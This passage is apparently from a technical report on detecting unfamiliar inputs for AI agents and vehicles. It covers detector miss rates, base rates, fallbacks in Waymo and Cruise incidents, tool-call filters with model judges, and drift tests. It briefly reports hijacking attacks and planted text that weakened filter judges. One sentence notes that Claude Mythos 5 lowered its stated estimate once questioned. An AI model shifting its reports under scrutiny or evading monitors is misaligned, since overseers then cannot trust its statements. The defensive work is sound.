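Finally, a *density model* estimates p(x), the probability density of the input under the familiar distribution, and flags inputs for which it is low. The best way to decide which distribution x came from is to compare p(x) with its density under the unfamiliar distribution, which the developer doesn't know. Without that comparison, a more accurate density model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example with familiar values centred on 0 and unfamiliar values centred on 2, both normally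 distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns lower density to larger values and reaches 0.92. With real pictures, larger models that fitted photographs of faces better were not consistently better at recognizing that other pictures weren't faces.

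### How well the scores work

The table gives miss rates from Müller and Hein for one strong image classifier, ConvNeXtV2-B, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The first two collections contain categories that resemble ImageNet's, and the other three differ more from ImageNet.

| Score | SSB-hard (similar) | NINCO (similar) | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 60.1% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 24.6% | 8.7% |
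| Energy | 47.8% | 30.1% | 39.5% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.0% | 40.9% | 32.9% | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 53.8% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 46.9% | 22.4% | 26.5% | 7.8% | 1.3% |

The best method misses an average of 35% of the similar pictures and 12% of the distant ones. It misses about 1% of the iNaturalist pictures, which show plants and animals, but nearly half of SSB-hard. The gap is comparable for CLIP. In tests by De la Jara and colleagues, a detector using a version of the highest class probability missed 31.9% of iNaturalist and 88.7% of SSB-hard. A more elaborate CLIP detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.967 on Textures and 0.842 on NINCO.

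Inputs that differ more from the training data are not always easier to detect. *AOE* (2026) reports that with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, detection based on the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.80 for similar pictures and 0.78 for distant ones.

A developer also can't simply adopt the detector that ranks first on a benchmark. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on CLIP with 17 image collections as the familiar data, and every detector missed more than 80% of unfamiliar images in at least one case. When the familiar data were satellite images and the unfamiliar data were ordinary photographs, the highest class probability missed 98% of the unfamiliar images, while the Mahalanobis distance missed almost none. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis distance missed 96% and the highest class probability missed 61%.

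They explain the reversals by two kinds of evidence. *Level* is how well the picture matches its best label, and *sharpness* is how far that label stands out from the rest. Even a familiar satellite image matches no label sharply, so sharpness gives little information about whether such an image is familiar. Their remedy measures how unusual an input is on the original score, level and sharpness, and uses the most unusual of the three results. Across five CLIP tasks, with the highest class probability as the original score, this cut the average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%. On another model, SigLIP2, it made detection worse on both ImageNet tasks. Developers therefore have to retest a detector whenever the model or its familiar data change, which for agents can happen every few months.

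### Why most flags can be false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Consider one that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99, well above most of the results just described. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, it produces:

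- 95 correct flags, from the 100 unfamiliar inputs
- 4,995 false flags, from the 99,900 familiar inputs

Only about one flag in 54 is correct. At the 53% detection rate that Mahalanobis++ achieved on SSB-hard, about one in 95 would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct at 95% detection.

Flags are also more likely to be right when unfamiliar pages are more common. During a strike, such pages might make up 10% of those the booking agent processes, and about two flags in three would be right. An employee who has learned to dismiss flags in quiet months would be wrong to dismiss them during the strike, when they are most useful.

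Agents make the problem worse because they take many steps. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a run of 100 entirely familiar steps triggers at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

To keep that chance at 5%, the developer has to lower the false-alarm rate per step to about 0.05%. Under the same normal curves, the stricter threshold catches only about 50% of unfamiliar inputs instead of 95%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, since a traveller with an unusual name may trigger one on every page. As a result, fewer runs contain a false alarm, but the same travellers get them repeatedly.

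### Whether unfamiliarity can be learned at all

Better scores would ease these trade-offs, but there are mathematical limits to what a detector can learn from familiar data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) ask when a method trained only on familiar examples is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as the number of examples grows. The same method must succeed for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated set.

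If the set has no restrictions, no method can do this. Suppose a developer's data contain fares from $80 to $900. Fares between $900 and $1,000 might be valid but rare, or they might all be typing errors. The same data could arise in either case, so a detector that handles the new fares correctly in one case will be wrong in the other.

Fang and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. In that setting, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can succeed only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs are technically finite, but there are far too many possible web pages for this to be reassuring. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

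In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen one negative result. They prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the developer may collect as many examples as each case turns out to need. But they also prove that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector then accepts an input if it lies within τ of a familiar example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. This is a nearest-neighbour detector, so the theorem helps explain why such detectors work when unfamiliar inputs are clearly different.

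Someone has to assume a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because it cannot be determined from data alone. An engineer may be able to justify such a distance for radar readings, but this is much harder for web pages, because a single added button can change the consequences of a click while leaving the page very close to pages the agent has seen.

### Whether the scores ask the right question

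Li and colleagues object instead that most scores measure something other than unfamiliarity. The highest class probability measures how sure the model is of its choice among known labels. Feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are, but a network has no reason to learn features it didn't need in training. In one test, they trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

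To find out how much a better scoring formula could help, researchers trained a reference classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar pictures in advance. In a difficult test with new categories, the classifier's error, measured as 1 minus AUROC, still exceeded 5%, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. The classifier was linear, so a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining cases. Even so, the test suggests that part of the failure comes from what the network has learned, which adjusting the score cannot fix.

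Adjusting the score has already improved these methods considerably. Across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, dividing features by their length reduced the average miss rate of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%. The best network reached 17.7%. Li and colleagues accept that training on many more categories also generally improves detection. A detector that catches most very strange inputs is useful even if it doesn't measure unfamiliarity exactly. But the lack of a flag doesn't show that an input is familiar, because the input may differ in a way that the network never learned to represent.

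### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

Operators care about unfamiliar inputs mainly because the agent may handle them badly, but many are harmless. If an airline changes the colours of its website, every page looks new, but the correct clicks are the same. An agent that stopped at every such change would be useless. Li and colleagues therefore argue that developers should often prefer a model that copes with a mild change to one that flags it.

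Training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can conflict with training it to recognize familiar things that look different. In *outlier exposure*, a developer trains a model to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues did this with a small image classifier, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects dropped by more than 10%.

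A miss rate alone can mislead, as a language test by Li and colleagues shows. They used BART, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and gave it sentences from two other collections. Detection based on its confidence scores missed more than 95% of inputs from the first collection and more than 92% from the second. The first collection poses the same task as the training data, so the model may have answered many of those inputs correctly, in which case accepting them did little harm. The second pairs questions with possible answers, a task the model's three labels were not designed for, so accepting those inputs is a real failure.

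Harm can also come from familiar inputs. No detector that examines only the agent's inputs could have caught the unannounced cut in the spending limit or the clinic's change of location.

A developer can check whether unfamiliar inputs lead to mistakes by comparing the unfamiliarity score with the model's actual errors. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo, did this for a network that finds objects in simulated street scenes. They measured how far each picture's hidden-layer features lay from the reference data and compared this distance with how accurately the network located objects. Accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew, and unrelated pictures, such as photographs of animals, stood out clearly. They did not test the method on real roads.

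### Monitors that check conditions directly

A vehicle can check some conditions without a learned score. An aircraft, for example, already measures its altitude, position and speed, and can receive reports of wind and visibility. A monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) compares these values with the domain's written limits and flags any that fall outside them.

*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a system of this kind under development at the German Aerospace Center. Engineers build a model of the ODD that includes constraints between conditions. A monitor might, for instance, allow a landing in strong wind or in poor visibility but not in both, which a list of separate limits cannot express. The engineers export the model in a standard format designed for cars, then use it to generate test scenarios inside the ODD and at its edges and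 to build the in-flight ODD monitor. A simulator varies rain, snow, fog and daylight so that engineers can test the edges and adjust the limits. The work is at an early stage and has not yet produced detection rates.

Unlike a feature distance, such a monitor can report which limit the aircraft crossed, and its errors come from sensors whose accuracy engineers can measure. But it misses any condition that the list omits. A network that mistakes street art for a bus will do so even in clear weather, at a permitted speed and on an approved road, and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

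Chen and Wang distinguish the ODD, which describes the outside world, from the *operational model scope*, the range of inputs that a particular network can handle. A car can be within its ODD and still encounter inputs that its network can't handle. A monitor for conditions and a feature-based detector therefore cover different failures, so a developer has good reason to run both, although their false alarms add up.

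The booking agent could also use direct checks. Ordinary software can verify that a website is on the tested list, that a tool's description hasn't changed since approval, and that a page contains only buttons that appeared in testing. The last check would have flagged the voucher page without estimating how unusual it looked. It would also flag every relabelled button, so an operator might apply it only to pages where a click can spend money or give up a right.

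### Scoring a whole run

The detectors described so far check one input at a time, but an agent can go wrong through a sequence of familiar steps. A delivery robot that circles the same block four times passes only familiar streets. A booking agent that books and cancels the same flight five times uses two actions that appear in many approved runs.

Probability makes the difference clear. If s_t is what happens at step t, the probability of a whole run is

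P(s_1, …, s_T) = P(s_1) × P(s_2 | s_1) × … × P(s_T | s_1, …, s_(T−1))

A detector that examines each step separately uses only P(s_t), the overall probability of the step. The probability of the whole run depends on how likely each step is given the steps before it. For example, cancellations might make up 5% of all actions, but only one booking in 1,000 might be followed directly by a cancellation. A run in which this happens five times is extremely unusual, even though each cancellation looks ordinary on its own.

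A detector can score a run by averaging the surprise, −ln P(s_t | earlier steps), over its steps. Multiplying the probabilities is not enough, because every long run is improbable. An ordinary run of 100 steps, each with a probability of 50% given the earlier ones, has a total probability of about 10^−30. The ten-step run with five strange cancellations has a far higher total, about 3 × 10^−17 if the bookings also have a probability of 50% each. The average surprise is 0.69 per step for the ordinary run and 3.8 for the strange one.

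Average surprise can hide one bad step in a long normal stretch. For example, when Serval raised the ledger-keeping model's count by 10, the jump was strange, but every later record followed correctly from the one before it. The average therefore looked more normal with each step, while the count stayed wrong. A detector can track the highest surprise so far alongside the average, or check the count against an independent source.

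A developer can also replace the surprise at each step with another signal, such as the feature distance of a language model's internal activations or the agent's own uncertainty. The developer can estimate that uncertainty by asking the agent for a probability, or by sampling its next action several times and measuring the disagreement. These signals can fail in the ways described above, because activations may not represent the difference that matters and an agent can repeat the same wrong action in every sample. Stated probabilities need particular care, since Claude Mythos 5 lowered its estimate that a target was real when a researcher asked why it was proceeding.

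Whatever signal the detector uses, the developer can set the threshold for whole runs instead of single steps, much as in conformal prediction. For example, the developer can take 99 approved runs that were not used to build the detector, record the highest strangeness score in each, and use the 95th smallest of these scores as the threshold. The detector then flags a new run as soon as any step scores above the threshold.

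If the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in it is at most 5%. Because the procedure counts whole runs, this holds however the steps within a run are related, even if false alarms cluster. The guarantee does require new runs to be similar in length to the old ones, since longer runs have more chances to exceed the threshold.

With the stricter threshold calculated earlier, the detector catches only about half of unfamiliar steps, but this matters less when an agent takes several in a row. If it takes five and the chances of detection are independent, the detector flags at least one of them 97% of the time. In the voucher example, a flag after the first unfamiliar page may come too late, because the agent gives up the refund with its first click there. The detector has only about a 50% chance of flagging that first page.

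## What a system does after it detects unfamiliar conditions

Even if a detector flags the voucher page in time, the booking agent still has to decide what to do next. It could leave the page alone, but the airline may hold a seat on the next flight for only twenty minutes. It could ask the traveller, but the traveller may be asleep. A *fallback* is the simpler or safer behaviour that a system switches to when it should not continue normally. A poor fallback can make a correct detection useless or lead to a worse outcome.

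### A capable controller with a simple backup

The *Simplex architecture* is a standard design in control engineering for using a component that engineers cannot prove safe. A capable but unproved controller normally runs the system while a monitor watches its state. If continuing could become dangerous, the monitor switches to a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for keeping a system safe in this way while it runs. The safety argument has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the backup. The capable controller can therefore be a neural network that nobody fully understands, and its developers can replace it without redoing the argument.

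The monitor has to switch to the backup while the system is in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. The monitor may leave the capable controller in charge only if the system is certain to still be in such a state at the next check.

Suppose that a car travels at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, and that the monitor checks the road every half second. If the backup brakes at 5 m/s², the distance the car needs is

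17.9 × 0.5 + 17.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 41 metres

On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 62 metres to stop. A monitor set for dry roads would switch 21 metres too late, even though both the monitor and the brakes would be working as designed.

A fallback is also certified only for certain conditions, and the change that triggers it can take the system outside those conditions too. The most important requirement is that the fallback be safe in the unfamiliar condition. The table lists common fallbacks and what each one depends on.

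| Response | Driverless car | Booking agent | Safe only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts or pulls over | Leaves the page untouched | Waiting does no harm |
| Slow down | Drives on at lower speed | Takes one step at a time and checks each result | The danger shrinks at low speed |
| Ask a person | Requests advice but keeps control | Asks the traveller about the voucher | Someone gives a good answer in time |
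| Reduce permissions | Stays off freeways | Compares fares but cannot buy | The remaining actions are safe |
| Hand over | Gives a human the controls | Passes the booking to an employee | The person is ready and knows what has happened so far |

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo stated in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood carried the car into a creek (AccuWeather, 2026).

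The approval was largely Waymo's own. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal law, and NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through recalls. The recall report refers to an "approved scope of operation" for Waymo's driving system, and Waymo itself changed that scope on the day of the incident.

The detector worked, but the car's response was wrong. The report describes the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop for a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Slowing down is sensible when a car cannot identify an object ahead, because the car gains time to look and any collision will be less severe. But a car that only slows down can still drive into water that is too deep. The Next Web attributes the incident to software that had no condition forcing a full stop for water.

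Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might let them drive onto a flooded road. Its interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' approved scope, excluding more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded higher-speed road. The remedy did not change what a car would do if it reached floodwater. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) recorded that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

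The interim remedy depended on knowing in advance where floods were likely. Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) that more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before the weather service sent a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one input to its monitoring. It did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

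One passenger gave the newspaper an even clearer example of an unsafe fallback. She said her car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a church car park that was also flooded.

Waymo suspended service in several cities. It resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September, after changing its software. CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) describes the changes as better detection of floodwater, adjusted navigation and faster reactions to changing weather. These changes address the car's own behaviour as well as the forecast.

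### Pulling over after a crash

An earlier case shows that a programmed fallback can add to the harm. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which operated under permits from California's regulators. The Cruise car braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped.

The software then had to either keep the car stopped or pull it over, depending on features of the collision such as the point of impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified the collision as lateral and tried to pull the car over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

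Pulling over is often a good rule because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is safe only if nobody is in front of the car or beneath it. The car was already in a safer state when it stopped, and it moved again because of a mistaken classification. A more cautious design would have required positive evidence of a clear path before the car moved.

Cruise recalled 950 units of the software and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its paused driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit after the crash, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) noted that no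 version of Cruise's driving system was still operating on public roads when the agency closed its investigation in January 2025.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Just as ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 test cases without a failure, ruling out rates this low takes 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision. Ordinary driving produces very little evidence about a fallback the car rarely uses. Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the error could recur. Testers can stage a situation such as a person lying under the car before approval, but only if they think of it.

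### When a whole fleet asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo carried passengers there under California's system of robotaxi permits, which the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission both issue.

Dark traffic lights were unusual, but Waymo's engineers had planned for them. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. A car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it crosses. During the outage, so many requests arrived at once that they formed a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The *San Francisco Chronicle*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026),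 reported that 1,600 vehicles stalled. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo says that confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages. Some invented numbers show how the same procedure can collapse in a large one. Suppose that 1,000 cars share 20 operators, and each operator can handle 60 requests an hour. On a normal day each car asks once every two hours, so 500 requests arrive per hour and the operators, who can handle 1,200, are busy less than half of the time. In an outage each car asks six times an hour:

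- Requests arriving: 1,000 × 6 = 6,000 an hour
- Requests answered: 20 × 60 = 1,200 an hour
- Growth of the queue: 4,800 an hour

If cars keep asking while they wait, a request made one hour into the outage will get an answer about four hours later.

If each car instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue eventually stops growing, but only because most of the fleet is waiting in it. The operators release 1,200 cars an hour, and a released car drives for an average of ten minutes before it sends another request. The queue levels off when 200 cars are moving and 800 are waiting, with an average wait of 40 minutes. About 500 cars would be waiting after the first ten minutes.

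Adding cars would leave more of them waiting. The number that can keep moving is the operators' capacity divided by each car's request rate, 1,200 / 6 = 200, regardless of fleet size. In a fleet of 2,000 cars, 1,800 would be waiting.

The staffing looked generous on the assumption that cars need help at different times. Cars that share a city and the same software no longer need help independently when conditions change for all of them at once. Copies of a booking agent have the same problem. If an airline adds a voucher button to its website, every copy that rebooks a passenger on that airline may ask the same travel desk about it on the same morning.

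The company can hire more operators or reduce how often its cars request help. Staffing for the worst hour in the example would take 100 operators, most of whom would be idle on a normal day. Waymo chose to give its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". If that cut the requests in the example to one an hour per car, the 20 operators could keep up.

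Referring fewer questions to people also means fewer human checks when conditions are least familiar. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so a car that refers fewer questions has to interpret more of their signals itself. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles that might not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had corrected the fault in software before filing the recall.

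Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests other causes of the delays. Wireless links may have failed along with the power, the cars may have rejected every option that the remote workers offered, or Waymo may have sorted the requests badly. These are speculations, but pictures from that day show robotaxis blocking one another. In a jam like that, answering requests in order of arrival can waste effort, because a car cannot use its answer until the car in front moves.

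Smith also questions whether a car that halts in a traffic lane to wait for help has reached a safe state. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

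The permits could address the queue directly. Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, two academic specialists in automated vehicles, told Reuters that operators whose fleets pass a certain size should face extra permit requirements to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Their proposal makes sense because evidence from a fleet of 100 cars would not reveal a queue that forms only with 1,000. Koopman gave the example of an earthquake, which could damage roads and communications as well as the power supply.

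### What a filter can guarantee for a tool-using agent

Developers can also put a monitor between a software agent and its tools. The monitor checks each proposed call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. In the theoretical paper *What Can Be Enforced?* (July 2026), Ray works out what such monitors can guarantee.

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and money under three rules. It must never email personal information to an unapproved recipient, never send anyone more than a set amount of money per day, and never send anything after the user withdraws its access.

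The filter can enforce the payment cap and the withdrawal of access exactly, because it only has to keep running totals and remember one event. Ray proves that a filter can enforce a rule exactly, without interfering in any run that obeys it, if and only if every violation happens at a definite step and the filter can track the rule with the memory and facts it has.

The requirement "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition because, when the agent proposes a payment, the filter cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow, and it cannot reverse the payment later. "Never leave a traveller without a flight home" fails for a similar reason if the agent must cancel one ticket before buying another.

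Like a formal proof, this exact guarantee holds however the mix of requests changes, but only if the information it relies on is correct. The daily cap, for example, needs a trustworthy clock.

The rule about personal information is different because no simple program can recognize every case. The filter needs a *judge*, usually another language model, to score how likely a call is to break the rule. The filter then blocks calls that score above a threshold. Ray shows that, for a single decision, the information available to the judge limits how good the trade-off between missed violations and needless blocks can be, no matter how that information is combined.

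Developers can certify the miss rate with a form of conformal prediction. They collect labelled violations, score them with the judge, and set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Misses can add up over a run, so to keep the share of unsafe runs within a limit δ, developers allow a miss rate of δ/H at each of the H steps. A 5% limit over ten steps allows a miss rate of 0.5% per step.

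The number of labelled violations limits what the developer can promise. With 18 of them, a new violation from the same source has a 1 in 19 chance, or 5.3%, of looking more innocent to the judge than any of the 18. Even a threshold that catches all 18 therefore cannot guarantee a miss rate of 5%, and the only rule that can is to block every call. The minimum number of examples for a permitted miss rate α is

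n = 1/α − 1

That is 19 for a miss rate of 5%, 199 for 0.5%, and 999 for 0.1%. A 50-step run needs the 0.1% rate to stay within the same overall limit. Ray notes that developers can avoid dividing the limit by the number of steps, H, by calibrating on whole runs, but then they have to collect whole runs as examples.

Ray's experiment ran into this limit. It repeatedly split 35 examples of harmful instructions in half, which left 17 or 18 for setting the threshold. With a 5% target, the filter blocked everything for all 23 judges tested. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones. These rates are not estimates for a working agent, because the examples were short instructions without the context of a real tool call. The minimum of 19 examples for a 5% target, however, applies to any judge.

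The guarantee assumes that violations in use are exchangeable with the labelled ones. It does not depend on how common violations are, so label shift alone leaves it intact. A different mix of permitted calls changes only the number of needless blocks. Several other changes can void it:

- The agent commits a kind of violation that was missing from the examples.
- The developer changes the rule, so that calls once permitted now count as violations.
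- An attacker alters the text that the judge reads.
- The filter's own blocks lead the agent to try something new.

Most of the judges that Ray tested with planted text missed more violations as a result. If tampering can raise the miss rate by up to η at each of H steps, the limit on unsafe runs rises from δ to δ + Hη. For example, an increase of two percentage points per step raises a 5% limit to 25% over ten steps.

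Ray tested the effect of blocking by running a small agent 949 times under each of three conditions, on tasks that included attempts to hijack it.

| | No filter | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The looser filter's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the stricter filter prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but another five succeeded only when it was on. The looser filter prevented 29, but another 22 succeeded only when it was on. Ray concludes that blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so a developer has to run the agent with the filter on to measure its effect and cannot predict it from recordings of unfiltered runs.

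The exact guarantee also assumes that a blocked call has no effect on the outside world. That assumption is right for a rule against sending money, but doing nothing can cause harm. If the booking agent has accidentally bought two tickets and the filter blocks it from cancelling one until the free cancellation period ends, the traveller pays for both, even though the agent broke no rule.

### When stopping costs more than continuing

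Ray gives a formula for weighing a block against its consequences. The filter should block a call if

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

where p is the probability that the call is a violation, λ is the cost assigned to a violation, and w is the cost of blocking a permitted call. Γ is how much more the rest of the run is expected to cost after a block than after an allowed call.

When unfamiliar pages were rare, about one in 54 of the flags from the previous section's detector was correct. Suppose that accepting a voucher on an unfamiliar page loses a $600 refund, and an unnecessary question costs $5 of an employee's time. The left side is then 600/54 − 5 × 53/54, or about $6. If an employee can answer at once, Γ is close to zero and the agent should ask. The agent should continue if the travel desk has a long queue and the fare is likely to rise by $20 before anyone answers.

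During a strike the queue is longer, but about two flags in three are correct. The left side is then about $398, so the agent should wait even if the fare rises by $100. When flags surge, the right choice depends on whether the danger each flag signals has grown along with the queue.

If Waymo's account is right, the danger did not grow much during the San Francisco outage. The cars crossed thousands of dark junctions successfully, but each extra question caused more delay as the queue lengthened. This supports Waymo's decision to make the cars ask less. The San Antonio flood calls for the opposite change, because an empty car can wait a long time before the delay costs as much as losing the car. With a passenger on board, the case for stopping would be stronger.

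Stopping can also be dangerous. On 18 November 2026, floodwater reached three feet in parts of San Francisco. One Waymo car halted in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it, according to local reports that Slashdot quotes. Another car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. A third stopped at a junction, and three remote specialists needed half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. Waymo then suspended the service for the rest of the day. If the cars had parked before the streets flooded, they would have avoided both the deep water and the blocked lanes, but that would have required an earlier warning.

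Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows why a broad restriction is sometimes better than a response on the spot. In April and May 2026, 13 of its cars entered such zones in three clusters of incidents. The software remedy described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) improved recognition of the zones, made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one, and allowed more remote assistance. The slowdown still depends on detection, so it does not help when a car fails to recognize a zone.

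Eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide while it worked on a final remedy. Unlike the earlier fixes, this restriction works even when a car fails to recognize a closed lane.

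Withdrawing cars can make travel less safe as well as less convenient. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on the affected routes, and passengers switch to human-driven cars, a long suspension could cause more injuries than it prevents. But the figure is a company average, so it is a poor guide to safety in a closed freeway lane or on a street under three feet of water.

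## Monitoring for drift and renewing approval

A fallback handles a single unfamiliar case, such as a flooded road or a voucher page. If conditions stay different, the operator must also check whether the original approval still applies. *Drift* is distribution shift that develops over time after deployment, and it may be detectable only across many cases. During a long strike, a detector that examines one input at a time can fail to flag any of the cancelled flights, even as the booking agent's overall failure rate rises above its certified limit.

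### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the company checks the agent every week with an ordinary statistical test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each test uses new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

Testing all the cases collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated that testing a growing set of normally distributed data ten times, each time at the 5% level, raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. If the testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

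The company could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, leaving about 0.1% for each. Every test then needs much stronger evidence, and the company has to fix the number of tests in advance. A *sequential test* avoids this by letting the company check the results after every case and stop whenever it likes, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen limit.

One way to build such a test is to place imaginary bets. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each labelled case that the agent fails more often than its certificate allows. With a certified limit of 1%, the operator might triple the stake after each failure and multiply it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, after each success. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

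0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1

The bet is then fair, and at any lower failure rate it loses money on average. Mathematicians call the running total of a fair bet a *martingale*. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 and never grows on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an operator who raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the agent runs.

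When the failure rate rises to 2.05%, as it did during the strike in the earlier example, the stake typically grows by about 0.25% per labelled case and reaches 20 after about 1,200 cases. If the failure rate jumped to 20%, the stake would reach 20 after about 15 cases.

These figures assume that the betting starts when the strike does. If the betting starts on the day of approval, when the agent fails in only 0.15% of cases, the stake falls below a hundred-millionth after 1,000 cases and has to recover before it can reach 20. Operators can solve this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a weaker one, that false alarms are on average at least a chosen number of cases apart. For an average gap of at least 10,000 cases, operators have to raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 10,000, and the strike would take about 3,600 labelled cases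 to detect.

### A bet against exchangeability

The same idea can test whether conditions have changed at all, without a certified failure rate to compare with. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2003) showed how in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*. Their method, a *conformal test martingale*, is a bet against exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction:

1. Give each new case a strangeness score, such as the unfamiliarity of the page or the error in the agent's cost estimate.
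2. Calculate p, the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange. If 4 of 100 cases are, p is 0.04. A random adjustment breaks ties.
3. Multiply the stake by f(p), where f is a betting rule whose average over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1.

If the cases are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever happened before, so no betting rule can make money on average. If recent cases are stranger than older ones, small values of p become too common, and betting on small values makes money.

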